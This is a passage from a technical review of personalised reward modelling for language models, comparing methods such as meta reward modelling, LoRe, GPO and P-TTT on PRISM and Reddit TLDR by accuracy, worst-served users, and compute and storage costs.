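Changing the weights isn't enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced the preference loss with one based on predicting text, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1%. Fixed weights aren't necessarily an obstacle, since ICRM follows reversed labels without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues didn't test ICRM, and their in-context baseline resembles the plain Bradley-Terry version that did much worse in Hong and colleagues' tests. Much of the gap may therefore come from the baseline's training method.

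The accuracy gap does not demonstrate the asymptotic bias proved for linear attention, because the experiments measure accuracy after four examples and the proof concerns probabilities as the number of examples grows without limit. The less accurate model also uses softmax attention, which Theorem 2 doesn't cover, and the more accurate method makes its correction with linear attention. Sun and colleagues describe earlier personalisation methods as adapting to unseen preferences "with asymptotic biases", but their proof doesn't extend to those methods.

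### Meta reward modelling

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, change even less for each user. In their meta reward modelling (MRM), a user's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, $r_w(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y)$, where $x$ is the question and $y$ the reply. Only the weights $w$ are personal. A new user starts from shared weights $w_0$, and a gradient step on that user's choices gives

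$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha\nabla L_u(w_0),$$

where $L_u$ is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Training chooses the starting point so that this one step works well. For each training user, the method takes the step on 10% of the user's pairs, measures the loss on the other 90%, and adjusts $w_0$ and the shared functions $\phi_k$ to lower that loss. Users with high losses count more. Singh and colleagues' few-shot preference optimisation, by contrast, keeps the weights fixed for a new user.

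Cai and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices. From PRISM they took 1,287 users with about six dialogues each. Reddit TLDR, in which annotators choose between two summaries of a post, provided 40 users with about 3,750 choices each. They assigned half the users to training and treated the rest as new, repeating this with 20 random splits. New TLDR users supplied 50 pairs for adaptation. In the version shown here, training users supplied 100 each. Accuracy on new users, in per cent, was:

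| | Weights change per user? | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no examples | no | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| GPO, a transformer that attends to earlier choices | no | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with choices and a persona in the prompt | no | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| LoRe | yes | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM, older embeddings | yes | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| MRM, newer embeddings | yes | 65.2 | 69.6 |

A pretrained reward model supplies the embeddings, which are numerical representations of replies. Most competing methods used the older embeddings, so the fifth row is the fair comparison. In that row, MRM beats GPO, the closest match to in-context inference, by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.0 on TLDR. Cai and colleagues mark only MRM with newer embeddings as significantly better than the best competitor.

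Even this small lead may not come from adapting to each user. MRM normally uses two shared functions. With only one, changing its weight can rescale the scores or reverse all of them, but can't otherwise change which reply ranks higher. Yet going from one function to two improved results only slightly, and adding more didn't help. Cai and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser for the per-user step, and Adam's first step moves each weight up or down by almost the same amount whatever the size of the gradient. If the optimiser starts afresh for each user, one step on two weights can produce only four reward functions. Testing the unadapted $w_0$ on new users would show how much the step contributes.

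An independent comparison is less favourable to personal weights. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained reward models on PRISM with a 0.5-billion-parameter network. A shared model predicted new users' choices with 77.9% accuracy. The personalised models ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%, and the lowest score came from training a small separate network for each user. A second shared model reached 62.1% because it averaged its scores over all tokens. That choice has nothing to do with personalisation, yet it mattered more than most differences between methods.

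The ranking changed on a version of TLDR where users had simple, opposed tastes in style and each new user supplied 100 choices. Two of the personalised models scored 82.6% and 87.0%, while the shared model scored 73.7%, so personal weights seem to help when users disagree sharply and supply enough data. Neither study reports how often PRISM users would repeat their own choices, so the highest achievable accuracy on PRISM is unknown, and label noise could be hiding differences between the methods.

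### Few or contradictory choices

Cai and colleagues varied the number of examples from new users. Every method they tested became more accurate with more examples, and MRM was the most accurate throughout. With few examples, the fixed-weight methods did better than LoRe, which improved noticeably only with more.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also combines shared reward functions, but fits a new user's weights fully instead of taking one step. It requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so unlike unrestricted logistic regression, it gives a finite estimate even when a user's few choices are perfectly consistent. But because of this restriction, the fitted reward can never imply a stronger preference on a pair than the strongest of the shared functions does, even with unlimited data. Updating weights for each user can therefore leave an asymptotic bias too.

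P-TTT also handles contradictory choices differently from a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the shared model gives reply B a probability of 0.9, and a user who judges this kind of pair twice picks B once and A once. In P-TTT the two updates cancel, and the prediction stays at 0.9. A small gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss lowers it, because that loss compares each choice with the current prediction, and an even split is some evidence that the user is indifferent. P-TTT's loss doesn't make this comparison, so P-TTT pushes the prediction further in the same direction even when a user's choices only confirm what the shared model already predicts.

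Averages can also hide people whom a method serves badly, so Cai and colleagues report the accuracy for the users with the lowest scores. For new PRISM users and the older embeddings, the figures in per cent are:

| | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | 64.9 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| Without extra weight on hard users | 64.5 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 52.7 |
| Without the learned starting point | 63.1 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 51.4 |

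The learned starting point helps more than the extra weight on hard users, but both effects are small. An accuracy of 37.9% is below the 50% that guessing would give, but it doesn't prove that the model fails a particular group. PRISM has few test pairs per user, so some users will score badly by chance. If every user had ten independent test pairs and the model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the worst tenth of users would still average about 37%. TLDR has far more test pairs per user, so chance matters much less there. MRM also led on TLDR's worst-served users, though Cai and colleagues show those results only in a graph.

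### Compute and storage

Sun and colleagues' objection to the cost of retraining applies to updating a whole model but not to the smaller updates:

| | Stored for each user | Work to adapt | Work for a new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The choices themselves | None | Read the examples and the replies |
| P-TTT | One vector per changed layer | One pass over the examples, no backpropagation | Read the replies |
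| MRM | Two weights | One gradient step on two weights | Read the replies |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | A full set of weights | Three steps of backpropagation | Read the replies |

P-TTT needs little storage because every example changes $W$ by the same vector $v$ times a different row of features. The system only has to keep the sum of those rows. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this is about 19,000 numbers per user, compared with 17 million for the changed matrices.

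Wang and colleagues timed the scoring of 32 test samples. P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the model and dataset. It was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the examples in the prompt and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues reset and fine-tuned the model again for every query, even from the same user, so the last comparison overstates how long fine-tuning would take for a regular user. A service could fine-tune once and keep the result, though it would have to store it. A service that puts examples in the prompt could likewise save the network's intermediate results for them.

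The method that predicts choices with the least computation may not be the best one for acting on them. Rezk and colleagues had language models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Some systems used a personalised reward model to guide the choice of each word, while others put the author's earlier preferences in the prompt. With language models of 3 billion parameters or more, putting examples in the prompt worked better than every reward-guided method. At 7 billion, retrieving relevant examples led by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. The comparison doesn't control for model size, because the reward models had only 0.5 billion parameters, while the larger language model processed the examples directly.
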